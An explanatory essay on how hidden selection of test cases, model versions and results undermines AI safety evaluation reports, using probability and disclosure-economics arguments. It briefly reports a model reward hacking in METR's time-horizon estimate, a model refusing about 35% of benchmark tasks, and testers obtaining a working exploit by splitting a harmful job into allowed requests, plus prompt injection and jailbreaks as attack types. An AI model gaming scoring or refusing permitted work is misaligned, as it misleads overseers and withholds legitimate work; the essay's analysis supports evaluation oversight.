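# Relying on AI safety evaluations when the selection of test cases cannot be checked

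## What is hidden when test selection cannot be inspected?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves dangerously, or could. The tester runs the system on a set of test cases and reports how it did. Each test case is a task, prompt or scenario with a rule for scoring the outcome. AI companies publish the results when they release a new model, usually in a document called a system card or model card. People outside the company use the results to decide whether to buy the system, connect it to something important or allow it onto the market.

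Suppose a developer reports that its system passed 100 of 100 test cases on refusing dangerous requests. One case asks for help making a nerve agent, another for a way into a hospital's network, and the system passes each case by refusing. An outside auditor receives only the 100 prompts and replies, reads them all and agrees with every score. The developer may have written 100 cases, run them once and reported the results, or it may have written 400, found that the system failed 60, and reported only 100 of the 340 passes. The auditor can't tell which happened, because the file would be the same either way.

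The test pool is all the cases the developer could have run or reported. The selection rule is the procedure, written or unwritten, that determines which cases, system versions and results reach the report. Selection is hidden when the reader cannot inspect that rule, or cannot inspect what it excluded. This section covers where selection happens and why outsiders rarely see it, and the next covers how much 100 passes are worth under different rules.

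### Developer, auditor and relying party

The developer is the organisation whose system is being tested. The auditor is an outside party that tests the system, or checks the developer's own tests, and reports a conclusion. A relying party is anyone who acts on that conclusion, such as a regulator, customer, insurer or member of the public. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, which would make many regulators relying parties.

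In one common arrangement, the developer runs the tests and the auditor reviews them, as in the 100-case story. In another, the auditor runs the tests and the public reads the auditor's report. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as expanding their work with outside evaluators. The public still has only a finished report to look at, as the auditor did in the first arrangement, even though the second sounds safer. The developer may still have shaped that report by supplying a particular version of the system or allowing only a few days for testing. The developer can also choose the auditor, and *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for what audit reports should contain, lists "opinion shopping" among the things to disclose. Its interviewees pointed out that developers give auditors access to proprietary models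 voluntarily. A newer arrangement puts an embedded evaluator inside the company with access close to an employee's, although OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Where selection enters

Writing test cases is itself a form of selection. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Choosing cases this way also biases comparisons between models, because a different model tends to do better on the cases an old model failed, even if it fails just as often on others. OpenAI notes a similar effect in its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), where it expected the older models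 to score badly because the attack prompts targeted earlier models.

Test results depend on the form of the cases as well as their difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the earlier Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 100% of single harmful requests about child safety. In longer conversations on the same subject, where a simulated user steered towards harm, it behaved appropriately throughout in 86%. A developer that had written only single-request tests would have had only the 100% to publish, and would not have knowingly hidden anything.

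The developer also chooses which version of the system to test and with what settings. It saves many snapshots of a model during training, and it can test any of them with or without the safeguards that customers will meet. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on its standard set of harmful requests twice. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time through the bare programming interface and 99.53% of the time on the claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds standing instructions. The failure rate is about eleven times higher in the first setting. Each number is accurate for its own setting, but a customer who builds a product on the bare interface needs the first. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, describes a worrying case in which a developer reports only on the model with safeguards in place,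 making it look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. A developer can also try many versions and report the best, as Meta did with 27 private variants on a chatbot leaderboard.

How evaluators treat faulty runs can greatly change the result. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a human would need. Counting every apparent success gave roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited a shortcut in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which describes this case, asks evaluators to show which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.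 METR's decision looks right, but a reader who saw only the 6-hour estimate would not know that a judgement about individual runs had roughly halved it. This matters because in a test of dangerous capabilities, a lower estimate makes the model look safer.

Refusals raise a similar problem. Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, and switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the evaluators compared models both on the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and on those where the older model contributed. If they had dropped the mixed runs without saying so, outsiders could not have known how much of the test was missing.

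A tester can also stop early. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated networks built for practising cyberattacks, and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported a weaker attacker. In the 100-case story, the equivalent is putting each dangerous request to the system only once. If a system complies on one attempt in a hundred, and the attempts are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of refusing all of 50 attempts. OpenAI's Astra card reports results as a function of the number of attempts, and counts a success only if the model resists all of them. A cruder way to stop early is for a developer to plan 500 cases, watch the results come in, and end the test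 after the first 100 have all passed.

Last, the developer decides what to publish. OpenAI retired two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models scored so high that the tests no longer distinguished between them. This is a sensible reason, and readers know about the retirement because OpenAI announced it. But if a developer runs a test once, dislikes the result and never mentions it, readers can't tell that anything is missing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) supports a larger role for model cards in governance but acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively.

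### Cherry-picking, filtering and fabrication

A developer that runs 400 cases and reports only 100 that passed is cherry-picking, because it knowingly chooses cases by their outcome. Filtering means choosing cases for some other reason, such as to remove duplicates, ambiguous prompts or runs in which a server crashed. Every competent tester filters, but even innocent filtering can favour the developer almost as reliably as cherry-picking does.

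Suppose scoring faults in 20 of the 400 cases produce ten false passes and ten false failures. An engineer who investigates only the failures will correct the ten false failures but miss the ten false passes. The pass rate will rise by two and a half percentage points, even though checking all 400 cases would have left it unchanged. This can happen without dishonesty, since the engineer could defend each correction. Corrections made after publication can leave a public record. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs, and recorded the revision in a change log. A developer that makes the same kind of correction before publication has no public log to record it in.

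Fabrication differs from selection in that the developer reports results the system never produced. An auditor with access to the system can often catch it by rerunning the 100 cases. Rerunning does little to expose selection, because most of the cherry-picked cases will pass again. A few will fail because replies vary from run to run and the system got lucky the first time. McCaslin and colleagues mention two scandals from other industries that show the difference. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions data and testing of its diesel cars. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, so the evidence existed but readers didn't have it. Staufer and colleagues treat fraud as a separate verification problem, which other fields handle with formal scrutiny and occasional lawsuits. The difference between cherry-picking and innocent filtering matters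 less to the relying party, because the cases are missing either way, though it affects whom to blame and whom to trust next time.

Selection is also separate from validity, which is whether a test measures the right thing. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* reduces validity to what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. A developer could let outsiders inspect every log and still have run a test that lacks validity. For example, one hundred blunt requests show little about a user who splits a dangerous job into harmless-looking pieces. Outside testers got furthest with Fable 5.1 this way. In ten sessions they split the job into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, and in four of those sessions they ended up with a working exploit, with help from a weaker model. A developer can also run a valid test and report only the part that went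 well.

### Why developers and auditors keep selection confidential

There are good reasons for much of the secrecy. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends openness by default but lists three kinds of material to withhold. The first is hazardous data. A test of weapons knowledge, for example, may need to include correct answers about making weapons. The second is what testers learn from attacking a model, since a full account of successful jailbreaks would show others how to repeat them. The third is part of the test set, because published cases end up in the training data of later models, which then score well on questions they were trained on. The network thinks this risk falls substantially only if evaluators withhold a large share of the cases.

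Auditors also worry about exposing their test cases to developers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Claude Fable 5 because a data-retention requirement would have exposed its private questions. A developer may therefore keep its system secret while the auditor keeps its test cases secret.

Failed versions and discarded runs can also reveal trade secrets about how a company trains its models. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and publish what they find, he reserved a right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards doubted that redactions would stay within those limits. She told Krywko in *Can independent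 AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that they "are going to be a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

These reasons justify withholding some facts much more than others. A developer that withholds dangerous prompts about nerve agents can still disclose, with little danger, that it wrote 400 prompts and reported 100. The AAIMES Network recommends that evaluators who withhold a dataset still explain how they created and validated it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead show the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Trade secrecy is a harder case, because a company may want to keep even the number of versions it tried from competitors.

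### What reports disclose now

Current reports often omit far more basic information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so readers usually have no second report to compare. In 51.9% of the groups of comparable results from several organisations, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Most of these results concern general capabilities, so the figures reflect reporting across the field more than safety testing in particular.

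Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on leading systems from 2023 to 2025. They ask that reports give the reasons, assumptions and limitations behind an audit, along with six kinds of information about it. They scored each report from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on how fully it gave that information, regardless of how good the testing was.

| Feature of an audit card | Examples of what to report | Average score, 0 to 2 |
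|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Expertise, experience with similar systems | 0.75 |
| What they evaluate | Exact version, parts of the system outside the scope | 1.25 |
| How they evaluate it | Method, reasons for it, how to read the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Type of access, earlier test results supplied, time and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Recruitment of the auditors, payment, non-disclosure terms | 0.15 |
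| Review and communication | Reviewers, channels for corrections, redactions | 1.10 |

The 20 reports scored lowest on the two features that would best show who controlled the test. Seven specified the auditors' access and resources. Three gave details of how the auditors were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even those details mostly concerned the people hired to provide human comparison scores. Of 21 governance frameworks, drawn from official rules and company policies, only eight called for disclosure about integrity and two about access.

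STREAM comes closer to covering the selection rule, with questions about the number of test items, the exact versions tested, the number of runs, and whether the developer registered in advance what result would prove its conclusion wrong. The *Audit Cards* checklist includes a question about whether the auditors had the resources to finish everything they had planned, which could reveal early stopping. But it has no question about how many cases the tester ran and left out, or how many versions the developer tried first, so the developer in the 100-case story could fill it in carefully without being asked directly about the other 300.

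## What do test results show when the selection rule is unknown?

The auditor with the developer's file of 100 passes might have narrowed the possibilities to two: a safe system that would fail 1% of the cases in the test pool, or an unsafe one that would fail 20%. If the developer drew 100 cases at random and reported every result, a safe system would pass them all with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.366 (treating the cases as independent), and an unsafe one with probability 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, about 1.8 billion, which measures how strongly the report supports "safe" over "unsafe". The auditor multiplies the odds on safety before reading the report by this ratio to get the odds afterwards. Even an auditor who began with serious doubts would end up practically certain that the system is safe.

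Now suppose the developer ran 200 cases and picked 100 passes to report. A safe system would pass about 198 of the 200 and an unsafe one about 160, so the developer could find 100 passes either way. The probability of the report is almost exactly 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the report should not change the auditor's odds. The prompts and replies could nevertheless be identical under both selection rules.

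### Protocols and the Monty Hall problem

So the auditor has to consider both the passes and how they got into the file. In probability theory, a protocol is the rule that determines what a person will be told in each circumstance. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, restates his 1985 position that updating on a fact is legitimate only if a protocol had already identified it as one of the things one might learn.

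The Monty Hall problem shows why the selection rule matters. A contestant on a game show picks door 1 of three, knowing that one door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. Whether the car is now equally likely to be behind either closed door depends on how the host chose which door to open.

| Host's rule | Chance that the car is behind door 1, once door 3 has shown a goat |
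|---|---|
| Opens a door with a goat, choosing evenly if both other doors have one | 1/3 |
| Opens door 3 whenever it hides a goat | 1/2 |
| Opens door 2 whenever it hides a goat | 0 |
| Opens door 2 or door 3 blindly, and happens on a goat | 1/2 |

The contestant sees the same thing in every row. Most people who discuss the puzzle are thinking of the first row, where switching wins two times in three.

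A common Bayesian answer is that one should condition on everything one has learned, including the fact that one learned it. Shafer thinks this concedes the point, because it requires a probability for every way the information might have arrived. He argues that stating this requirement openly makes it obvious that people often can't meet it. In his earlier *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, he warned that anyone who updates on every piece of news without a protocol can fall into paradox, and that whoever provides the news may be able to manipulate them. He allowed that an argument without a protocol can still persuade if nobody chose the information in a systematically biased way. But he could find no way to make "systematically biased" precise except by specifying a chance mechanism, which would bring the protocol back. This exception doesn't help the auditor much anyway,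 because the developer supplies the file and wants it to look good.

### When the naive reading is correct

The naive reading treats reported results as all the results, or as a random sample of them. This is sometimes valid, and Grünwald and Halpern set out exactly when in *Updating Probabilities*. The chance of receiving a given report must be the same in every state of the world consistent with that report, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. Selection that meets this condition is ignorable, meaning the auditor can ignore it and still get the right answer. *Ignorability for categorical data* uses the term "face-value likelihood" for the calculation that leaves selection out.

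What a reported pass shows depends on how the developer chose which result to report. Suppose a developer has four test cases and reports only a pass on case 1. The system might pass all four cases, or it might pass only case 1. If the developer runs all four and reports one of the passes at random, the chance of this report is 1/4 if the system passes every case and 1 if it passes only case 1. The report therefore favours the worse possibility by four to one, though a reader who ignored the selection rule would think it favoured neither. If the developer instead picks one case at random, runs it and reports the result whatever it is, the chance is 1/4 either way, and that reader would be right.

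Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition rarely holds when more than one of the possible reports could be true at once. Suppose the developer will send one true message, either "case 1 passed" or "case 2 passed". When only case 1 would pass, the developer has to send the first message. To meet the condition, the developer must then also be certain to send that message whenever both cases would pass. By the same reasoning, the developer must be certain to send the second message when both would pass, but it can send only one. The condition can be met only in degenerate situations, such as when the two cases can never both pass. The Monty Hall problem has the same structure, so no rule the host could follow makes the naive answer right for both of the doors he might open.

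The condition is guaranteed to hold for all probabilities only if no two possible reports can both be true. Grünwald and Halpern also describe a random procedure that always satisfies it. Someone divides the possible states into groups, without regard to which state is true, and then reports which group contains the true one. For a tester, that means choosing the cases without regard to how the system will do on them, running them, and reporting every result. Choosing the cases in advance isn't enough, because a developer that saw an earlier version fail certain cases can leave them out of the next plan, follow that plan exactly, and still break the condition.

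The auditor can't check any of this from the reports alone. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any pattern of reports is compatible with coarsening at random. They add that making the reports fit this assumption may require treating some states as impossible that a sensible person would consider possible. Research on selective publishing has the same problem. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) gives an example in which a publisher screens results by how likely the true effect is to be positive. A third of the published results come from negative effects, but the results look exactly as they would if every true effect were positive and every researcher reported honestly.

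### Eddington's net

Philosophers usually approach the problem through the requirement of total evidence, which tells people to reason from the strongest statement of what they know. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, illustrates it with a case from Eddington. Someone who wants to know whether a pond holds mostly large or mostly small fish uses a net that catches one fish at a time, and its holes are too big to hold a small one. They catch a large fish, but the catch would have been large whichever kind was more common. Similarly, "the system passed these 100 cases" leaves out how the passes were obtained. The stronger statement is that the developer produced 100 passes by a method that would have produced them from a safe or an unsafe system.

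On Kotzen's rule, an auditor who knows something about the net should count it as evidence along with the catch, and compare how probable the two were together under each hypothesis. Kotzen argues that taking the net as given, and asking only how probable the catch was with that net, goes wrong when the choice of net depends on the pond. He imagines a research assistant who knows what is in the water and wants the catch to come from the majority. The assistant hands over a wide-holed net if the fish are mostly large and a fine one if they are mostly small. Being handed the wide-holed net is therefore excellent evidence that the fish are mostly large, and catching a large fish with it adds nothing.

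A developer is like the assistant because it has usually run the system before deciding how to report the results. Suppose one in ten developers with a safe system would filter their results, and five in ten with an unsafe system would. If the auditor learns that this developer filtered, the 100 passes provide no evidence about safety, but the filtering is evidence that the system is unsafe, because developers with unsafe systems are five times as likely to filter. An auditor who takes the filter as given would miss this evidence.

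Kotzen's rule can also show that a seemingly worthless result is evidence. Suppose a developer draws 100 cases at random, once, and publishes a report only if the system passes them all. A safe system would get a report published 37% of the time and an unsafe one practically never, so the existence of a report is strong evidence that the system is safe. An auditor who takes publication as given would wrongly conclude that the perfect score is worthless because it was inevitable. The inference to safety depends on the developer having drawn only once, which the auditor may have no way of knowing.

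### A ceiling on what passes can prove

Usually the auditor neither knows that the developer filtered nor knows that it didn't. Let q be the probability that it picked 100 passes from a larger set, and assume for now that q is the same for safe and unsafe systems. Otherwise it drew 100 cases at random and reported them all. The likelihood ratio is then

(q + (1 − q) × 0.366) ÷ (q + (1 − q) × 0.0000000002).

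If the auditor puts the chance of filtering, q, at 0.1, the likelihood ratio in favor of safety is about 4.3, down from 1.8 billion with no filtering. If q is 0.01, the ratio is about 37. Starting from even odds, the auditor would end up 81% confident of safety with q at 0.1, and 97% confident with q at 0.01. The ratio can never exceed 1/q, however many passes the developer adds, because its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least q. For these 100 passes to give a ratio of 1,000, an auditor who can't inspect the developer would have to trust it enough to put the chance of filtering below about 1 in 2,700.

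More passes can even make things worse.

| Passes reported, no failures | Ratio if q = 0 | Ratio if q = 0.01 | Ratio if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| 24 | 166 | 54 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 billion | 37 | 4.3 |
| 300 | about 6 × 10^27 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | about 10^92 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If there is a one-in-ten chance that the cases were filtered, 100 straight passes are slightly weaker evidence of safety than ten, because even the safe system fails 1% of the time. An unfiltered file of 1,000 cases should contain about ten failures, so an auditor who sees none learns little except that somebody filtered the file. If a safe system never failed, more passes would push the likelihood ratio in favour of safety towards 1/q, where q is the chance of filtering.

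*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) finds the same rise and fall in confidence in quite different settings, including police line-ups. Gunn and colleagues took error rates from eyewitness experiments, then supposed that one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can then bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one line-up in ten thousand is that bad, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to an ancient Jewish rule that a court had to acquit a defendant it condemned unanimously. In their models, if a faulty test still carries a little information, confidence dips and then rises again as agreeing results accumulate. An evaluation is a faulty test of this kind when the developer can hide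 only a few failures, so knowing the number of runs would help.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses similar arithmetic for catastrophic risk, with the example of a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Similarly, once a safety report makes it seem very unlikely that a system is unsafe, most of the remaining doubt is about how the developer produced the report.

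When a report shows zero failures in 100 cases, it can't be overstating the number of failures in those cases, even though an unknown rule might have hidden passes as easily as failures. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about extreme estimates, which have almost nowhere to move except towards the middle. They also mention a remedy, which is to add a second argument whose flaws are independent of the first's. If another evaluator produced its own file of 100 passes, with an independent 0.1 chance of filtering, the two ratios would multiply to about 18 and the ceiling would rise from 10 to 100. Two evaluators who got their cases from the same developer wouldn't have that independence.

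The calculation so far assumes that developers of safe and unsafe systems filter equally often. This is generous, because a developer with a safe system can usually publish an honest sample without embarrassment, while one with an unsafe system has more to gain from filtering. If the chances of filtering are 0.1 for the safe system and 0.5 for the unsafe one, as with the research assistant, the likelihood ratio for 100 passes falls to 0.86, so a perfect report counts slightly against safety. In general, the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the chance that the developer of an unsafe system would filter, however rarely developers of safe systems do so.

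### Knowing nothing about the rule

All this requires a value for q, which the auditor may feel unable to give. In *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, De Cooman and Zaffalon examine what can be concluded without assuming anything about the process that hides information. They imagine a perfectly accurate test for a disease that 1% of people have, and a patient whose result is missing. If nothing is known about why results go missing, the probability that the patient is healthy could be anywhere from 0 to 1, rather than the 99% that a naive reading would give. It would be 0 if only positive results went missing, and 1 if only negative results did.

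This conclusion is uncomfortable because the doctor knew more before hearing about the missing test than after. De Cooman and Zaffalon accept it. The only remedy they see is to learn how results come to be missing, and anything the doctor learns that way will narrow the range without contradicting it. By the same reasoning, the 100 passes are compatible with any probability of safety.

van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Probability Updating*, want a single number instead of a range. They treat updating as a game against someone who chooses what to reveal so as to make prediction as hard as possible, and look for the prediction that does best in the worst case. Suppose you know that I have rolled a fair die and must tell you truthfully either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. I say {1, 2, 3, 4}. The naive reading gives each of those numbers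 a probability of 1/4. But I had to say it if I rolled a 1 or a 2, whereas with a 3 or a 4 I could have named the other set. Under a standard way of scoring predictions, the safest answer is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4.

For the 100-case file, the most obstructive developer would produce 100 passes whatever the system was like. The auditor's best defence is then to keep the odds they held before seeing the report. That seems a better instruction than "anything from 0 to 1", and it is a reasonable default for somebody who has to act today. But it requires information the auditor may lack, including probabilities for the possible states before the report arrived and a list of the reports the developer could have sent. For some games, the best response also depends on how predictions are scored. Van Ommen and colleagues note that people who send information rarely try to be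 as uninformative as possible. They give the example of a company that may want to present its performance in the best light. A reader who anticipates that motive can sometimes do better than the default.

In the game-show problem, total ignorance of the selection rule is probably rarely the right description. A contestant who doesn't know how the host chooses when both other doors hide goats still knows that the host must open one of those doors and show a goat.

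That keeps the probability that the car is behind door 1 between 0 and 1/2, so switching never lowers the chance of winning, and the contestant can decide without knowing the rest of the rule.

Developers want to look safe, so they are much more likely to hide failures than passes. Suppose the auditor is sure that the developer either reported a random sample or filtered for passes, and that unsafe developers filter at least as often as safe ones. The likelihood ratio for 100 passes then lies between 0.37 and 1.8 billion. The lower bound means that a clean report can't count heavily against the system. The upper bound is no use until the auditor can say how often an unsafe developer would filter. If an unsafe developer would filter at least one time in twenty, the ratio can't exceed 20. Auditors usually know something about how results were selected, but they tend not to know this filtering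 rate, on which the strength of a clean report depends.

### Why one failure proves more than 100 passes

One genuine failure, correctly scored and produced by the system in question, proves that the system can fail, however the tester found it. Selection doesn't limit what the failure proves, because a system that never fails has no failures to select. Outside testers ended up with working exploits in four of their ten sessions with Fable 5.1, which showed that their method could work. This would be true even if they had tried and abandoned 500 other methods first.

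Mayo (2018), in *Tour III Auditing*, gives examples from other fields of searches that don't weaken the evidence they find. After thalidomide caused birth defects, researchers took quite some time to find an animal in which the drug had the same effect, the New Zealand rabbit. The earlier failures didn't make the rabbit result less convincing, because the effect was already known to be real and researchers were looking for a way to reproduce it. Similarly, when investigators search a DNA database for a criminal, each person ruled out makes the eventual match slightly stronger if false matches are rare enough.

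When the selection rule is unknown, a selected result proves only that the system can produce that result. A selected pass on a refusal test adds little, because nobody doubted that the system can refuse some dangerous requests. The relying party wants to know that it will refuse nearly all of them, and a handful of chosen refusals can't establish that. A single failure, however, can refute a claim that there are none. In tests of dangerous capabilities, success is the more informative result because it proves that the system has the ability, while a selected failure proves little.

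A selected failure provides almost no information about how often a system fails. A critic who tries 1,000 random cases will almost certainly find a failure in a safe system that fails 1% of the time, as well as in an unsafe one, so publishing only that failure doesn't help anyone tell the two apart. A single failure matters a great deal if it is a working recipe for a nerve agent, since one may be too many, but much less to a customer comparing how rude two systems are.

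### Severe tests and stopping rules

Under Mayo's more general standard for evidence, a claim is well tested only if the method would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. Selective reporting violates this standard because it makes a favorable result likely even when the claim is false. If someone tests 20 independent effects, none of them real, using a 5% threshold for significance, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. Mayo describes a study of infant training from around 1950 in which William Sewell ran 460 significance tests and found 18 significant results, 11 of them in the direction that Freudian theory predicted. Chance alone would have produced about 23 significant results. Sewell reported the whole search and concluded that the theory was in serious doubt. Someone who reported only the 11 could have presented the study as support for the theory.

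The 100 filtered passes are a poor test of safety by both severity and the likelihood ratio, because the method would have produced the same file from an unsafe system. The dispute is about cases where the tester hides nothing. Likelihoodists hold that data bear on hypotheses only through the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data observed. Mayo quotes the epidemiologist Steven Goodman, who wrote that adjusting for considerations that have nothing to do with the data "defies scientific sense". According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), most Bayesians agreed until recently that selection requires no adjustment. The paper also describes an opposing view, which replaces the ordinary likelihood with the probability of the data given that they were selected.

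Stopping rules illustrate the likelihoodist view. Suppose a tester reports 98 passes and two failures, with the second failure coming last. The tester may have planned to run exactly 100 cases or to stop at the second failure. The plan affects how many arrangements of passes and failures were possible, but that number is the same for the safe and unsafe systems, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. The ratio is about 2.9 million in favour of safety under both plans. A tester also can't easily abuse this by continuing until the results look good. If the system is unsafe and the tester reports every case, the chance of ever reaching a ratio of 20 in favour of safety is at most 1 in 20, however long testing continues.

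That guarantee depends on fixing both hypotheses beforehand, and Mayo's best objection is about cases where people don't. A researcher can search the data for an impressive pattern, choose the hypothesis that best fits it, and get a likelihood ratio of about 20 over chance. The probability of getting such a ratio by searching is much higher than 1 in 20. A likelihoodist can reply that a hypothesis tailored to the data should start with a low probability, but Mayo thinks this drops the strongest complaint, which is about the search itself. She seems right that the search should be reported, however one then accounts for it.

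Unlike stopping early, suppressing results changes the likelihoodist's own calculation. The auditor now has to consider how probable it is that the developer would show these 100 passes, which depends on what the developer would have left out. The developer described earlier planned 500 cases and stopped after the first 100 had all passed. If those really were the first 100, stopping did not weaken the evidence on either view, since an unsafe system would almost never pass all of them. A developer that starts again after each failure and reports only its last unbroken run of passes is suppressing results. Even so, an unsafe system would need about 42 cases on average to produce ten passes in a row, and about 25 billion to produce 100 in a row. If the developer could pick out scattered passes, it would need only about 125 cases to collect 100. An auditor who could confirm that the 100 cases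 ran consecutively, with none removed, would therefore have strong evidence even without knowing how many had come before.

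## Can a sceptical reader correct for selection?

Readers of a safety report know that the developer wants to look good, and the developer knows this. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, such awareness is enough to make sellers disclose bad results. If readers assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, the seller gains nothing by leaving it out. If this argument applied to the auditor with the file of 100 passes, the auditor could rely on suspicion instead of inspecting the selection.

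### How silence gives a developer away

Suppose ten developers have run the same safety test and scored 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Each can publish its score or stay silent, but can't publish a false one. Customers pay a silent developer according to the average score they expect among silent developers. If nobody published, they would expect 5.5 from everyone, so the developers scoring 6 to 10 would do better by publishing. That leaves the developers scoring 1 to 5 silent, and customers now expect 3. The developers with 4 and 5 publish, which lowers the expectation to 2. The developer with 3 publishes, the expectation falls to 1.5, and the developer with 2 publishes as well. Only the developer with 1 has no reason to publish, and customers can work out its score from its silence.

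Economists call this unravelling. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the benchmark result in research on disclosure. It assumes that customers know every developer has a score, can trust published scores, and know that developers want to seem safer. It also assumes that publishing costs nothing, that customers draw the right conclusion from a developer's silence, and that developers expect them to. Finally, it assumes that a developer can publish everything it has, so customers notice when something is missing.

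The file of 100 passes fails that last condition because an auditor who doesn't know how many cases the developer ran can't tell whether any are missing. If the auditor knew that the developer had run 400 cases, they could draw conclusions from the 300 missing results, and unravelling could begin. A developer with 395 passes would publish all 400 results to distinguish itself from one with 340.

### When there may be nothing to publish

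Unravelling can also stall when readers notice that a result is missing. In 1985 Ronald Dye pointed out that they may not know whether a silent party has any evidence to disclose. Suppose there are twenty developers, of which ten have the scores from 1 to 10 and ten never ran the test. The untested systems are just as good on average, at 5.5, but their developers can't prove that they have no score, so customers can't assume that a silent developer has the lowest score. In equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by changing strategy alone, the developers with scores of 1 to 4 stay silent alongside the ten untested ones. Customers rate a silent developer's system at about 4.6 on average, so the developer with a 5 gains by publishing and the one with a 4 doesn't.

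Even a little doubt about whether a silent developer has a score lets the worst developers withhold theirs. If only one developer in ten lacked a score, those with scores of 1 and 2 would still not report them, and customers would expect about 2.9 from a developer that reported nothing.

The customers in this example are rational and right on average. They still overrate the developer that scored 1 and underrate the untested ones, and can't tell which is which. Someone deciding whether to connect a particular system to a hospital network needs to know about that system. Outsiders often have this problem with AI developers. A missing result on biological weapons, for example, may mean that the developer disliked the result or never ran the test. A law requiring every developer to run a named test would remove the second explanation, but readers still wouldn't know how many times the developer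 had run it.

### The best of a known number of results

A developer that runs a test several times and publishes only the best score leaves no visible gap in its published results. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, find that such a score can tell a reader more than a single random score would, assuming the reader knows that the developer picked the best of k results and knows k.

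Suppose a score is the system's true quality plus some random noise. Picking the best of k scores raises the published score, but a reader who knows k can subtract the expected increase. Selection also changes how much the published score varies around its new average. The reader gains if the best scores vary less than single scores do, and loses if they vary more. The calculations below show the effect of picking the best of ten scores for three kinds of noise.

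| Noise | Average upward push from picking the best of 10 | Standard deviation of one random score | Standard deviation of the best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Gumbel | 2.30 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Exponential | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.24 |

Normal noise follows a bell curve, and very high values are so rare that the best of ten scores seldom lands far above its usual value. Exponential noise has a longer upper tail, so the best score often depends on one unusually high result. It is also never negative, so a score can't fall below the true quality. This makes low scores especially useful, since a score of 3 proves that the quality is at most 3, but picking the best of ten throws them away. With Gumbel noise, a distribution that statisticians use for extreme values such as floods, the best of k scores has exactly the same distribution as a single score, moved up by the natural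 logarithm of k. The reader can subtract that amount and learn as much as they would from a single unselected score.

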